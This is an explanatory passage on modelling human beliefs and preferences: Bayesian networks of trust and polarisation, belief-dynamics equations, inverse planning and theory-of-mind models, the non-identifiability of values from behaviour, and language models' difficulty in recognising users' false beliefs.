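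When the researchers reminded participants that the tests couldn't both be right, 43 per cent became more certain in the condition where the theory predicted this, compared with 22 per cent in the control group. Where the theory predicted that they would become less certain, 63 per cent did, compared with 39 per cent. Without the reminder, the shifts were in the same directions, but the most common response to the polarising evidence was still to become less certain (40 per cent). Prior beliefs influenced how people read the evidence, as the network predicts, but many people seem simply to have moved towards the middle when two results disagreed. Such a network could therefore predict the direction of a group's shift correctly and still be wrong about a large share of its members.

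No network of this kind can make it rational for people to expect their belief to move in a particular direction on average, though they may expect it to change. Before the agency speaks, Tom's belief is at 0.5, and he expects the reassuring announcement with a probability of about 0.64. If it comes, his belief will fall to 0.43, and if it doesn't, it will rise to 0.63. The average of these two values, weighted by how likely each is, is 0.5, where he started. This is called the martingale property, and it holds for everyone who follows Bayes' rule.

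Someone who moves to a town where almost everyone votes differently may be able to predict which way her opinions will drift. The philosopher Kevin Dorst argues in *Rational Polarization* that models like Jern and colleagues' cannot justify such predictable shifts, whatever background beliefs they include. He thinks the shifts can still be rational, and drops the standard Bayesian assumptions to allow for them. His *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian* uses ideological sorting as its example of predictable belief change. Whether or not Dorst is right about rationality, his argument suggests that a Bayesian network may describe well how someone responds to one announcement but poorly predict how ten years in a political community will change their beliefs.

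### Distrust of climate scientists

The probabilities in the vaccine example were invented. Cook and Lewandowsky (2016), in *Rational Irrationality*, estimated theirs from an experiment on belief in human-caused climate change, with 325 participants in the United States and 400 in Australia. Half of the participants read that 97 per cent of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming. The researchers crossed this with a second treatment, a quotation from a climate scientist with strong credentials. The quotation had small effects that did not depend on the other variables.

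People who read the message estimated on average that 91 per cent of scientists agree, compared with 57 per cent among those who had not read it. In Australia, the message increased acceptance of human-caused warming most among supporters of free markets, who were more sceptical to begin with. In the United States, strong supporters of free markets who read the message accepted human-caused warming less, and trusted climate scientists less, than similar people who had not read it.

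Cook and Lewandowsky's network has four nodes. Worldview, measured by support for free markets, has arrows to belief in human-caused warming and to trust in climate scientists. Both of those have arrows to the evidence, the scientific consensus. Without the worldview node, the network has the same structure as the vaccine network, with scientists in place of the agency.

Before fitting the network, the paper illustrates it with rough values based on earlier research. A strong supporter of free markets starts with a probability of 0.1 that humans are causing warming and 0.1 that the scientists are trustworthy. The probability of a consensus is 0.9 if both are true, 0.5 if neither is true, and 0.1 if only one is true. On learning of the consensus, this person's belief in human-caused warming falls from 0.1 to about 0.04. For someone at the other end of the free-market scale, who starts at 0.9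 for each, that belief rises to about 0.98.

The researchers then fitted eight probabilities to the answers in each country. The most important was the probability of a consensus among scientists if human-caused warming is false and the scientists are untrustworthy. Its fitted value for the United States was 0.84, and it has the same role as the 0.8 in the vaccine table. If someone expects untrustworthy scientists to agree on a falsehood, their agreement gives that person no reason to believe them. Cook and Lewandowsky suggest that such people suspect collusion or "groupthink".

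That reading is plausible, but the researchers inferred the number instead of measuring it. They didn't ask participants how likely scientists would be to agree on something false, which would have tested the explanation directly. The "before" beliefs came from the control group and the "after" beliefs from the group that read the message, so nobody observed an individual's belief moving the wrong way. The difference between the countries was also statistically borderline. The interaction of country, worldview and message had a p-value of 0.042 for how much warming people attributed to humans and 0.060 for acceptance of human-caused warming. The study shows how to get from survey data to a specific hypothesis about reasons, but the evidence for this hypothesis is thin.

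### Beliefs that depend on other people

Nora and Tom changed their minds alone. People also influence one another, and a group may be arguing about several connected claims at once. Friedkin, Proskurnikov and colleagues (2016), in *Network science on belief system dynamics under logic constraints*, combined the two processes in one equation:

X(t+1) = A W X(t) Cᵀ + (I − A) X(0)

- X(t) is a table of beliefs at step t, with a row for each person and a column for each statement. An entry of 1 means certainty that the statement is true, 0 certainty that it is false, and 0.5 complete uncertainty.
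- W contains the social influence. Row i gives the weight that person i puts on everyone's stated beliefs, including their own, and each row adds up to 1.
- C contains the links between statements. Row j says how far belief in statement j depends on belief in each of the statements, and these rows also add up to 1. The T means that the matrix is transposed (its rows become columns), which the multiplication requires.
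- A gives each person's openness to influence, from 0 to 1, along its diagonal and has zeros elsewhere. A person's openness is 1 minus the weight they put on themselves in W.
- I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so I − A measures how firmly people hold on to X(0), their starting beliefs.

At each step, people average the beliefs they hear, adjust each belief to fit the others, and mix the result with their initial beliefs.

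Suppose two colleagues, Ines and Carl, hold beliefs about whether a vaccine went through proper trials and whether it is safe. Ines is certain about the trials (1.0) and Carl is less sure (0.6). Both have a belief of 0.4 that the vaccine is safe. Each gives equal weight to the other and to themselves, so every entry in W is 0.5 and both have an openness of 0.5. Belief about the trials depends only on itself, while belief in safety depends half on belief about the trials and half on itself. The rows of C are therefore (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5).

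Averaging first gives 0.8 for the trials and 0.4 for safety. The links then move safety to 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6. Finally, each person mixes these values equally with their own starting beliefs.

| Step | Ines: trials | Ines: safe | Carl: trials | Carl: safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| Final | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.53 |

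They began with the same belief about safety, and both changed it because talking about the trials reminded them of a reason that bears on safety. Without the links, their belief in safety would have stayed at 0.40. If both had started certain that the trials were inadequate, with 0 in that column, their belief in safety would have settled at about 0.27.

Friedkin and colleagues apply the model to the American debate over invading Iraq. In February 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell argued at the United Nations that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction, that they were a real and present danger, and that a pre-emptive invasion would be a just war. In the matrix for this argument, belief in the second and third claims depends entirely on the first. The simulated population starts out nearly certain that the weapons exist, unsure about the danger and nearly certain that an invasion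 would be unjust. These differences persist without the links between the claims, but when the links are included, the population reaches a confident consensus that all three claims are true. If belief in the first claim collapses, as it did when no weapons turned up, belief in the other two collapses too.

In another simulation, a faction that is not influenced by anyone holds all three claims at 0.10, and everyone else eventually moves to 0.10 too. A further simulation has six policy-makers who are all fairly sure that the weapons exist (0.84 to 0.96) and nearly certain that the war would be unjust (they give the claim that it would be just 0.04 to 0.16). Only three of them think that the existence of the weapons settles whether the war is just. But each of the other five gives one of those three a weight of 0.8, and the whole group, including the three who saw no such connection, converges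 on a certainty of about 0.94 for every claim.

These simulations reproduce the direction in which the polls moved, but the researchers chose the input numbers for illustration, so the results show only that the mechanism could have caused the change. *Graph-Theoretic Analysis of Belief System Dynamics under Logic Constraints* (2018) examines mathematically whether the beliefs of such a group settle, how long that takes and where they end up. The answers depend on both the social network and the links between statements.

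The equation's links are also cruder than a Bayesian network's. "If there are weapons, the war is just" does not imply that the war is unjust without weapons, since something else might justify it. But a matrix that copies belief in the first claim to the third makes the two beliefs rise and fall together. The simple version also cannot reproduce Tom's case. All its weights are zero or positive, so raising one belief can never lower another, and it cannot make the same announcement count as evidence for a claim with one listener and against it with another. It models how changes in belief spread between linked claims, but does not explain why the claims are linked.

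### From an interview to a graph

Cook and Lewandowsky chose their arrows from earlier research, and Friedkin and colleagues took theirs from a speech, but a model of one person's reasons needs arrows that come from that person. In *Position: Simulating Society Requires Simulating Thought*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) propose a framework called Generative Minds, or GenMinds, that gets them by interviewing the person. They intend it for simulating populations in policy research, where they think language models now give plausible opinions with no stable beliefs behind them.

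A language model conducts the interview, asking, for example, why the person supports a policy and what they think it influences. Software breaks the answers into small causal fragments, which Li and colleagues call motifs. Each motif consists of concepts joined by arrows. Each arrow has a confidence score and a sign that shows whether the cause raises or lowers the effect. Motifs that share a concept join there to form a graph of the person's beliefs. Since many people mention the same motifs, the framework can also collect them across interviews into a map of commonly held explanations.

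The paper's example is an interview about surveillance cameras. The software extracts the fragment "transparency affects the crime rate, which affects public safety" from one answer, and "transparency affects both privacy concerns and the crime rate" from another. Once these are joined, a researcher can ask what would happen if a city made its use of cameras more open, written do(Transparency = high) in causal notation. The "do" means that someone sets the variable from outside, which differs from finding out that it is high. A resident who discovers that her city is open about its cameras may conclude that it is well run in other ways, and so expect less crime. She can't draw that conclusion if a court forced the city to be open. To represent the court order, the modeller removes any arrows that point to transparency, sets it to high and recalculates everything downstream. The probability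 of privacy concern falls from 0.7 to 0.3, and the probability that the person opposes surveillance falls from 0.7 to 0.2.

A survey network cannot make this kind of prediction because its links have no direction. The prediction would also be valuable for anyone trying to interpret a judgement, since it identifies which fact, if changed, would change the person's mind. But Li and colleagues propose this approach and do not report testing it. They don't say whether the interviewee became less opposed when told of more transparency, and they leave the comparison of such graphs with real people's reasoning to a proposed benchmark called RECAP.

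### Getting the arrows out of speech

The surveillance example shows how an extraction can go wrong. When the interviewer asked how surveillance might affect public safety, the person answered that "it can reduce crime by aiding investigations with more transparency, which increases public safety". "It" refers to surveillance, but the extracted fragment begins with transparency and leaves surveillance out. A graph built on this reading would predict that more transparency reduces crime, when the person may have meant that surveillance does.

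The probabilities are also hard to get from interviews. Li and colleagues propose to derive confidence scores from how often a respondent mentions a link or how much they emphasise it. But people talk more about what is interesting or disputed than about what they consider obvious, so emphasis may not reflect how strongly they believe something. A full probability table also needs far more numbers than an interview supplies. An effect with four causes, each either present or absent, needs 16 probabilities, and few people could give them if asked.

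In *The Emergence of Causal Curiosity from Prior Causal Belief Networks*, Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built networks from about 15 million cause-and-effect pairs found in the posts and comments of 15 Reddit communities. According to its developers, the language model that found the pairs had a precision of 0.883 and a recall of 0.865, so about 12 per cent of what it marked as causal was wrong, and it missed about 13 per cent of what it should have found. That is good for a single link, but if the misses are independent, the chance of finding all the links in a chain of three is only about 65 per cent. A chain with one link missing gives no prediction from one end to the other.

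To join the pairs into a network, Shi, Jiang and colleagues reduced each cause and effect to its main noun. Rising interest rates and falling interest rates would both become "rates", so an intervention on that node would have no clear meaning. They acknowledge that the automatic process adds noise through parsing errors and ambiguity, and may represent beliefs incompletely. These errors may partly cancel out in their networks, which describe communities using millions of comments, but would not in a graph of one person based on a single interview.

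### Concepts that are missing and arrows that form a loop

Updating a Bayesian network changes the probabilities only of variables that it already contains. If Tom hears that a refrigeration failure may have spoiled some batches of the vaccine, a network with nodes only for safety, honesty and the announcement has no node for the refrigeration failure. The modeller has to add a node and new probabilities, and Bayes' rule does not determine which node to add or what the probabilities should be.

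A fixed list of concepts is a more serious limitation the more often people bring in new ones. In the Reddit communities, an average of 91.7 per cent of the nouns in "why" questions from 2023 had already appeared in the community's causal network for the previous three years, ranging from 84.8 per cent for a dating forum to 95.8 per cent for football. This suggests that a fixed list can cover most of what a community asks about, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Networks drawn from so much text contain a great many nouns, an old noun can express a new idea, and one person's interview would yield a much shorter list.

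Bayesian networks also forbid loops, in which a path of arrows leads from a variable back to itself. People do hold beliefs that form loops, such as that poverty causes illness and illness causes poverty. GenMinds requires a graph without loops, so it would have to drop one of these two arrows. The usual remedy is to give each variable a separate node for each period, so that poverty this year affects illness next year, but this multiplies the number of probabilities to estimate. Friedkin and colleagues' equation allows loops because it already proceeds in steps and its matrix C can link two statements in both directions.

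The ban on loops applies only to the arrows, so a person's inferences can still run in both directions. Tom's belief about the agency affects his view of the vaccine, and evidence about the vaccine would affect his view of the agency, even though no arrow connects the two nodes directly.

### Whether people's judgements are coherent

The probabilities in a Bayesian network must be consistent with one another, and people's often aren't. Li and colleagues anticipate the objection that their graphs would make people look more consistent than they are, and reply that they want "grounded incoherence", in which a simulated person reaches contradictory views in the way a real one would. That is a reasonable aim, but a single Bayesian network cannot achieve it. If someone says in one part of an interview that cameras probably reduce crime and in another that they probably don't, the network can give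 that claim only one probability. To represent both views, the modeller would need separate networks for separate contexts and a rule for when the person uses each.

Experiments on simple causal problems give some idea of how far people depart from coherence. Dettki (2025), in *Causal Strengths and Leaky Beliefs*, analysed human answers to eleven questions about situations in which two independent causes can each produce one effect, the same arrangement of arrows as in the vaccine example. She fitted a "leaky noisy-OR" network, in which each cause gets its own chance to produce the effect:

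P(effect) = 1 − (1 − b) × (1 − m₁)^c₁ × (1 − m₂)^c₂

Here c₁ and c₂ are 1 if the corresponding cause is present and 0 if it is absent, and m₁ and m₂ are the strengths of the causes. The leak, b, is the chance that the effect occurs when both causes are absent. The network accounted for about 94 per cent of the variation in human judgements that Dettki had left out of the fitting.

By that measure people reason very much like a causal network, but their answers broke two of its rules. First, if the causes are independent and people don't know whether the effect has happened, learning that one cause is present should not change their belief about the other, but it did. Second, once people know the effect has happened, learning that one cause is present should make the other seem less likely, because there is less left to explain. People did this, which is called explaining away, only weakly.

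Suppose the effect is a metallic taste in tap water and the causes are old pipes and a fault at the treatment works, each with a probability of 0.5. If each cause has a strength of 0.8 and the leak is 0.1, the probability of old pipes is 0.89 for someone who tastes metal and knows that the works is fine, and 0.54 for someone who tastes metal and knows that it has a fault. With strengths of 0.5 and a leak of 0.4, the two probabilities are 0.64 and 0.55. So weak explaining away can be coherent if the person thinks there are other causes that nobody has mentioned. Dettki makes a similar point, that some leak is justified where people are uncertain about unobserved causes. But nothing in the network can justify believing that one independent cause bears on the other before the effect is known. The fitted network always treats the causes as independent at that stage, so the 94 per cent figure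 does not show that people break this rule.

In the network, Tom discounts the announcement because a dishonest agency could also explain it. If people give too little weight to alternative explanations, Nora's and Tom's different levels of trust in the agency will make their beliefs differ less than the calculation implies.

Dettki gave the same questions to more than 20 language models, some of them in several settings. In 24 of 30 cases the model explained away more strongly than people did, and OpenAI's o3 followed both rules. A language model that reads an interview and fills in what the speaker left unsaid may therefore produce a graph that is more orderly than the speaker's own reasoning, and its changes would be hard to spot afterwards.

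## Inferring what someone believes from what they do

Interviews and surveys rely on what people tell a researcher, but people also reveal beliefs by acting on them. Someone who carries an umbrella on a dry morning probably expects rain. Inverse planning turns this reasoning into a calculation. The observer starts with a model that predicts actions from beliefs and goals, then works backwards from an action to the beliefs and goals that would make it sensible.

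### A walk past a café

By Bayes' rule,

P(belief, goal | action) ∝ P(action | belief, goal) × P(belief, goal)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The observer calculates the right-hand side for every combination of belief and goal, then divides each result by the sum of all the results.

Suppose Maya walks past café A and goes into café B. Beforehand, the observer thinks she is equally likely to prefer either café, and that there is a 0.2 chance she thinks A is closed, whichever she prefers. The observer also assumes a 0.9 probability that she acts on her beliefs and preference, which means going to B if she prefers A but thinks it is closed.

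| Maya's preference and belief | Prior | Chance of going to B | Product | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers A, thinks A is open | 0.40 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| Prefers A, thinks A is closed | 0.10 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Prefers B, thinks A is open | 0.40 | 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.62 |
| Prefers B, thinks A is closed | 0.10 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.16 |

The products add up to 0.58, so the chance that Maya prefers A is (0.04 + 0.09) / 0.58, or about 0.22. If the observer had started with a 0.8 chance that she thinks A is closed, the result would be about 0.45, and the observer would have learned almost nothing about her taste from her walk. An observer who assumed she knew A was open would put the chance at 0.10.

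Watching Maya do the same thing for a month hardly helps. If her belief about A stays the same and her slips are independent from day to day, the 0.22 falls only to about 0.17 and the 0.45 to about 0.44. Repetition makes it very unlikely that she prefers A, knows it is open and keeps going to B by accident, but a lasting false belief about A explains her behaviour as well as a preference for B does.

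A change in what Maya knows is much more informative. Suppose that after the first walk, the observer who puts the chance that she prefers A at 0.45 sees her read an "open" sign on A's door. If she goes in, that chance rises to 0.88, and if she walks on, it falls to 0.08.

### The food trucks

Psychologists call the ability to reason about what other people think and want "theory of mind". *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011) proposed that people do this by inferring beliefs and desires together. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) compared such a model with people's judgements.

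In their main example, a hungry student leaves his office to look for lunch. Three food trucks (Korean, Lebanese and Mexican) sometimes come to campus, but there are only two parking spots. He can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far one. He walks past the Korean truck and around the building, sees the Lebanese truck, and goes back to the Korean one. Most people conclude that he wanted Mexican food and thought the Mexican truck was probably there, although that truck never appears in the scene.

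The model reaches the same conclusion by combining assumptions about how he sees, learns and plans:

P(b₀, b₁, d, v, s | a) ∝ P(a | b₁, d) × P(b₁ | v, b₀) × P(v | s) × P(b₀, d, s)

Here s is the situation, v is what he sees, b₀ and b₁ are his beliefs before and after seeing it, d is how much he likes each truck, and a is what he does. The model assumes he sees whatever is in his line of sight, updates his beliefs by Bayes' rule, and usually chooses the route that best balances how much he likes the lunch against how far he has to walk. The last term is the observer's prior. The full model repeats the calculation at every step of his walk.

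In one experiment, 16 people watched an animated figure and rated how much it liked each truck and what it had believed was in the far spot. In another, 176 people saw only the figure's path and its order of preference among three food carts, and had to work out where the carts were. Some carts could be closed, so a figure that sees the cart in the north, checks the west and returns north has probably found its favourite closed in the west and settled for its second choice. The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and people's average ratings.

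| Model | What the figure wants | What it believed | Where the carts are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Figure always knows the truth | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Cues from movement only | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

A model that assumes the figure has only true beliefs cannot predict people's ratings of the figure's beliefs, and it predicts their ratings of the figure's desires less well than the full model does. The alternative model in the bottom row does not represent the figure's mind, and instead uses weights fitted to people's answers to turn movement towards a spot directly into a rating. It predicted belief ratings as well as the full model, though its predictions fell mostly into two clusters and missed finer differences. The cart results are better evidence for the full model, because the alternative did much worse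 there even with 48 fitted weights.

Much of the 0.91 correlation for desires comes from broad differences between types of scenario. The 73 scenarios fell into seven types, such as going straight to the near truck or checking the far parking spot and coming back. Within a type, people's desire ratings hardly varied, and the model's predictions for individual scenarios did not help explain the variation that remained.

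All these correlations measure agreement with observers. The figure was a triangle following a scripted path, so it had no beliefs to check their inferences against. Baker and colleagues raise the possibility that people assume others are acting rationally in settings where they aren't. If so, the model could accurately describe how people interpret one another and still be wrong about what someone believes. An AI system built to interpret people in the same way would make the same errors.

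### Judging sentences about beliefs

The food-truck model produces probabilities, but people usually describe beliefs in words such as "might" and "must". In *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind*, Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) connected these words to probabilities. They animated a player searching a maze for keys hidden in boxes, which the player needed to reach one of four gems. Some participants wrote sentences about what the player believed, and about 200 others rated how likely such sentences were to be true.

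LaBToM uses a small language model to translate each sentence about a player's beliefs into a formula about probabilities. "The player believes that box 3 might contain a red key" is true if the player thinks the probability that the box contains one is at least 0.20. The threshold is 0.75 for a plain "believes" and 0.95 for "must". LaBToM then uses inverse planning to work out how probable each combination of goal and beliefs is, given the player's behaviour. It scores the sentence by how much that behaviour supports it over its negation, treating the two as equally likely beforehand.

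In one maze, the player first walks away from box 3, and both people and LaBToM rate it more likely than not that the player believes box 3 is empty. When the player finds box 2 empty and turns back towards box 3, both ratings fall. The ratings for "the player initially believed that box 3 was empty" fall less, since the player may have thought only that the key was more likely to be in box 2.

LaBToM's scores correlated at 0.76 with people's average ratings, and at 0.81 when the researchers corrected the translations. A version in which the player always knew where the keys were reached only 0.10. The best result for OpenAI's GPT-4o was 0.52, even though the researchers gave it a picture, a written account of what the player did and people's ratings of other sentences about the same scene. It often gave high ratings to sentences that people thought unlikely. The best result for Google's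 Gemini 1.5 Pro was 0.23.

The comparison favours LaBToM somewhat, because the researchers chose its thresholds to maximise the correlation with these same ratings. Both language models date from 2024, and much stronger ones now exist, so the gap may have closed. Scale is the harder limit, because LaBToM considers every combination of goal, beliefs and key locations. These mazes had at most 5,940 combinations, and the slowest calculations took about 20 seconds for each step the player took. Ying and colleagues say it does not scale readily to large sets of possible beliefs. Someone reading a contract or a news report could hold far more beliefs about it than a player could about three boxes.

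### Preferences of people who are mistaken

AI systems that infer what people want from their choices usually use a simpler model of the person. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for the reward function that would make someone's behaviour optimal, or optimal apart from random slips. Maya's false belief about café A instead causes the same mistake every day. A system that assumed she knew A was open would put the chance that she prefers A at about 0.001 after only three days.

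*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes a model that infers preferences, false beliefs and temptation together. It gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could predict this person's smoking very well and still be wrong about what they value.

The model represents temptation with hyperbolic discounting, which weights a reward d steps in the future by 1 / (1 + kd), where k sets how impatient the person is. If k is 1 and each step is a day, $110 tomorrow is worth $55 now, so the person takes $100 today. If the choice is between $100 in 30 days and $110 in 31 days, the amounts are worth about $3.23 and $3.44 now, so the person prefers to wait for the $110. Some simulated people foresee that they will change their minds and plan around it, while others don't.

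In one example, a person takes a long route to a vegetarian café, passing a closed noodle shop. A shorter route would have passed a doughnut shop. The person may have been avoiding the temptation of doughnuts, or may have wanted noodles and not known the shop was closed. If the person was nearly sure the noodle shop was open, the route makes most sense for someone who likes noodles. If the person thought it was closed, the route gives no information about whether they like noodles.

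When Evans and colleagues asked 40 people to explain this route, people most often gave the kinds of explanation that scored highest in the model, with false beliefs and plain preferences ahead of temptation. In another test, a person chose the doughnut shop twice and once took the long route to the vegetarian café. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the vegetarian café, and 54 per cent of 50 participants agreed. The researchers count this as support, but with a margin of error of 7 points, 54 per cent is not clearly different from an even split. The result is still evidence against a system that simply counts choices, because everyone should then have answered "doughnuts".

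As in the food truck study, the researchers used other people's guesses as the standard. They name finding an alternative as a priority for further work.

### Why behaviour alone cannot separate values from errors

Every calculation so far assumed something about how people turn beliefs and preferences into actions, such as the 0.9 in Maya's case. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that an observer cannot also learn this process from behaviour.

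One model represents a person's values as a reward function R and adds a planner p, which turns any reward function into a way of behaving. The planner contains all the person's competence, biases and mistakes. The observer sees the person's policy π, which specifies what the person does in every situation, and looks for a pair with p(R) = π. With unlimited data, the observer can already predict the person's behavior perfectly, so the only open question is which pair explains it.

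Any reward function will do, because some planner always turns it into the observed behaviour. If Maya always goes to café B, all of these fit:

- She likes B, and she does what she likes.
- She doesn't care where she goes, and B is a habit.
- She hates B, and she reliably does what she likes least.

Any explanation with planner p and reward R has an opposite, with reward −R and a planner that chooses the same actions given −R as p does given R. Both explanations predict the same behavior in every situation, so no experiment on Maya could tell them apart. An AI system that tried to help Maya using the wrong explanation would do the opposite of what she wants.

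Scientists often choose between theories that fit equally well by taking the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and argue that choosing the simplest makes matters worse by favouring odd explanations over sensible ones. A short program can work out a person's behaviour from any explanation that fits it, so no such explanation can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. The odd explanations come close to that minimum because a few extra lines of code can construct them from a list of what the person does. A sensible explanation is more complex because it has to record how strongly each bias affects each decision, and nobody has a short formula for such details. In an experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they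 would pay for goods, and more so for chocolate than for wine.

The paper proves that the odd explanations are simple and that the opposite of a sensible explanation is about as simple as the original. Both proofs assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent one in which the sensible explanation happened to be the shortest program. The paper conjectures that the sensible explanation is more complex than the odd ones, and supports this with evidence about how much human judgements of rationality vary.

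### Replies to the argument

People regularly infer what others want, and often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, but point out that their theorem applies to human observers too. If people succeed, they must share assumptions, not learned from observation alone, about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour. An AI system could also use these assumptions, which the paper calls normative assumptions, if someone managed to write them down. The paper suggests looking for the smallest sufficient set.

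The 0.9 in Maya's case is such an assumption. If the observer replaced it with 0.1, so that she usually did the opposite of what suited her, the probability that she prefers A would rise to 0.88 after a single walk to B. Nearly everyone would reject 0.1, but nothing in her behaviour rules it out. According to interpretationists, being rational enough for others to predict is part of what it means to have beliefs. They could therefore dismiss the third explanation without further evidence, though that would not settle how much error to allow for in the first.

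Asking Maya directly does not avoid the problem, because what she says is also behaviour and the same theorem covers it. Her answer helps only if she is sincere and knows her own beliefs and motives. That assumption is reasonable when she says she thought the café was closed, but weaker when she explains why she smokes. The paper notes that people judge even their own values differently depending on the order of the questions. Human feedback on an AI system's work is also behaviour, and it leaves a related ambiguity.

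Some researchers treat apparent errors as the best a person can do with limited time and brainpower. This would constrain the planner, the model of how people turn goals into actions, but Armstrong and Mindermann reply that the approach seems extremely difficult in practice. If the theory justifies the errors as suited to the environment in which people evolved, it also assumes that human goals are roughly the same as maximizing reproductive fitness, which they are not.

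False beliefs are probably easier to infer than errors in general. A false belief usually has a cause outside the person, such as an old timetable or a building that blocks the view, and a modeller can look for that cause. This is why the line-of-sight rule in the food-truck model is so useful. It lets an observer infer the student's beliefs from what he could see as well as from where he walked. An observer can also use Maya's reaction to the "open" sign to tell a false belief from a preference for B, as long as the observer still assumes that she mostly does what suits her. A bias that she carries into every café leaves an observer with much less evidence.

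### Learning people's errors from data

A system could learn how people plan instead of assuming it. Armstrong and Mindermann call one such attempt promising. It starts with a planner that is rational apart from random noise, then adjusts that planner to fit someone who makes systematic mistakes. The starting point acts as a normative assumption because it keeps the search close to explanations in which people more or less pursue what they want.

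Another way to infer beliefs is to watch people whose goals the researcher already knows. Yu, Kasumba and colleagues (2024), in *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention*, recruited 190 people online to steer a player around a small grid and told them which goal to reach. A neural network trained on their moves predicted the next move of people outside the training data with 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 45 per cent for predictions based on everyone taking the shortest path. On a simpler grid, the figures were 84 and 71 per cent.

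Because the goal is fixed, anything unexplained in the moves must come from the planner, which removes the ambiguity. But the researchers had to assume that people adopted the goal, which is safe in a game with small payments and less so elsewhere. The gap between 79 and 45 per cent may also overstate how irrational the players were, because a grid often has several equally short routes, and a player who takes a different one from the baseline has made no mistake.

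### What people believe about an AI partner

People also form beliefs about the AI systems they work with, including what those systems are trying to do. Yu, Kasumba and colleagues give the example of a person and a robot who need both a hydrant and an extinguisher to put out a fire, and cannot talk. The hydrant is closer to the person. A robot that ignores the person's beliefs will expect the person to take the hydrant, and will make the longer trip to the extinguisher. If the robot heads for the hydrant instead, the person can see what it intends and fetch the extinguisher, and the team finishes sooner.

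In their main game, a person and an AI player move around a grid at the same time. Each can reach either a star or a triangle, and they score only if both reach the same shape. The belief model treats the person as an inverse planner who watches the AI player's moves:

B(g | moves) ∝ λ(g) × Π π(aᵢ | sᵢ, g)

B(g | moves) is the person's belief that the AI player is heading for goal g, λ(g) is their belief before it moved, and π(aᵢ | sᵢ, g) is the probability they would assign to move aᵢ in position sᵢ if g were the goal. Π means multiplying these probabilities together over all the moves. The full formula also allows for chance in how positions change. For π, the researchers used the network trained on human moves, assuming that people expect an AI player to move about as imperfectly as a person would.

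People who watched ordinary AI players were poor at identifying the players' goals. They were right 55 to 60 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. In a related test with 200 people, the belief model matched their individual guesses 57.6 per cent of the time, compared with 49.8 per cent for a version that expected the player to take the shortest path. Assuming that everyone guessed correctly would have matched 59.4 per cent. The model therefore captured a little of how people interpreted the AI player, but it predicted their guesses less well than the correct answer alone.

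The model was nevertheless useful for planning. When the researchers rewarded an AI player for moves that let the belief model infer its goal, people identified the goal significantly more often. In the final experiment, 400 people each played 30 games with one of five AI partners. The partner trained with the belief model scored highest, significantly above one trained only on how people move. On one grid, it first moved up to show that it wanted the star, and 10 of its 12 human partners also went to the star. A partner trained by playing against copies of itself moved down, which gave no clear signal, and only 5 of 13 people matched its goal.

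Including people's inferences about their partner's goal also improved predictions of the people's moves in these games, from 61 to 73 per cent, but the comparison model picked the person's goal at random. Much of the benefit may therefore come from clear signalling, which needs only a rough idea of how people interpret movement. Yu and colleagues tested only small grids and, as they note, assumed that people's beliefs and behaviour stay the same, which may not hold for someone who works with an AI system for a long time.

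### Language models and a user's false belief

However a system infers beliefs, it must distinguish what a person believes from what is true. The versions of the food-truck and maze models that could not do this failed badly. A chatbot must also make this distinction when a user tells it something false. If a user says she believes her tap water contains lead, and it doesn't, the chatbot should answer no when asked whether the water contains lead, but yes when asked whether she believes it does.

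Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025) reports that James Zou and colleagues used 13,000 questions to test whether 24 language models could recognise people's beliefs. When a statement began "I believe that", models released since GPT-4o in May 2024 were on average 34.3 per cent less likely to acknowledge a false belief than a true one, and older models were 38.6 per cent less likely. Instead of acknowledging the false belief, the models corrected the user. The newer models had enough factual knowledge to judge true and false statements correctly about 91 per cent of the time.

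The newer models also did much better when the belief was someone else's. With phrases such as "Mary believes that", their accuracy fell by only 1.6 per cent, compared with 15.5 per cent for the older models. This suggests that the newer models could represent a false belief but had trouble when the person who held it was the one asking. Training a chatbot to correct misinformation could produce that pattern, though the results don't establish the cause.

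The test covers only models from 2025 or earlier, so its percentages may not apply to current ones. The mistake would matter for alignment wherever it persists, because a system that replaces a user's belief with the truth will also misread the user's choices. For example, Maya tells an assistant that café A is closed on Mondays, but the assistant knows that it opens every day. When the assistant sees her walk past on a Monday, it needs to remember what she believes, or it will conclude that she doesn't like the café.

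## Language models that answer as a particular person or group

An assistant that remembers that Maya thinks café A is closed has stored one belief that she told it. Researchers have also tried to get language models to answer as a particular person would when that person hasn't yet been asked the question. They describe the person in a prompt, or train the model on many people's answers, and then ask it the new question. A survey network covers only the questions in its survey, and an inverse planner covers only the beliefs its designer listed, but a language model will answer any written question. Its answers mix beliefs with values and preferences because the surveys that researchers use as tests mix them too.

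### A demographic profile

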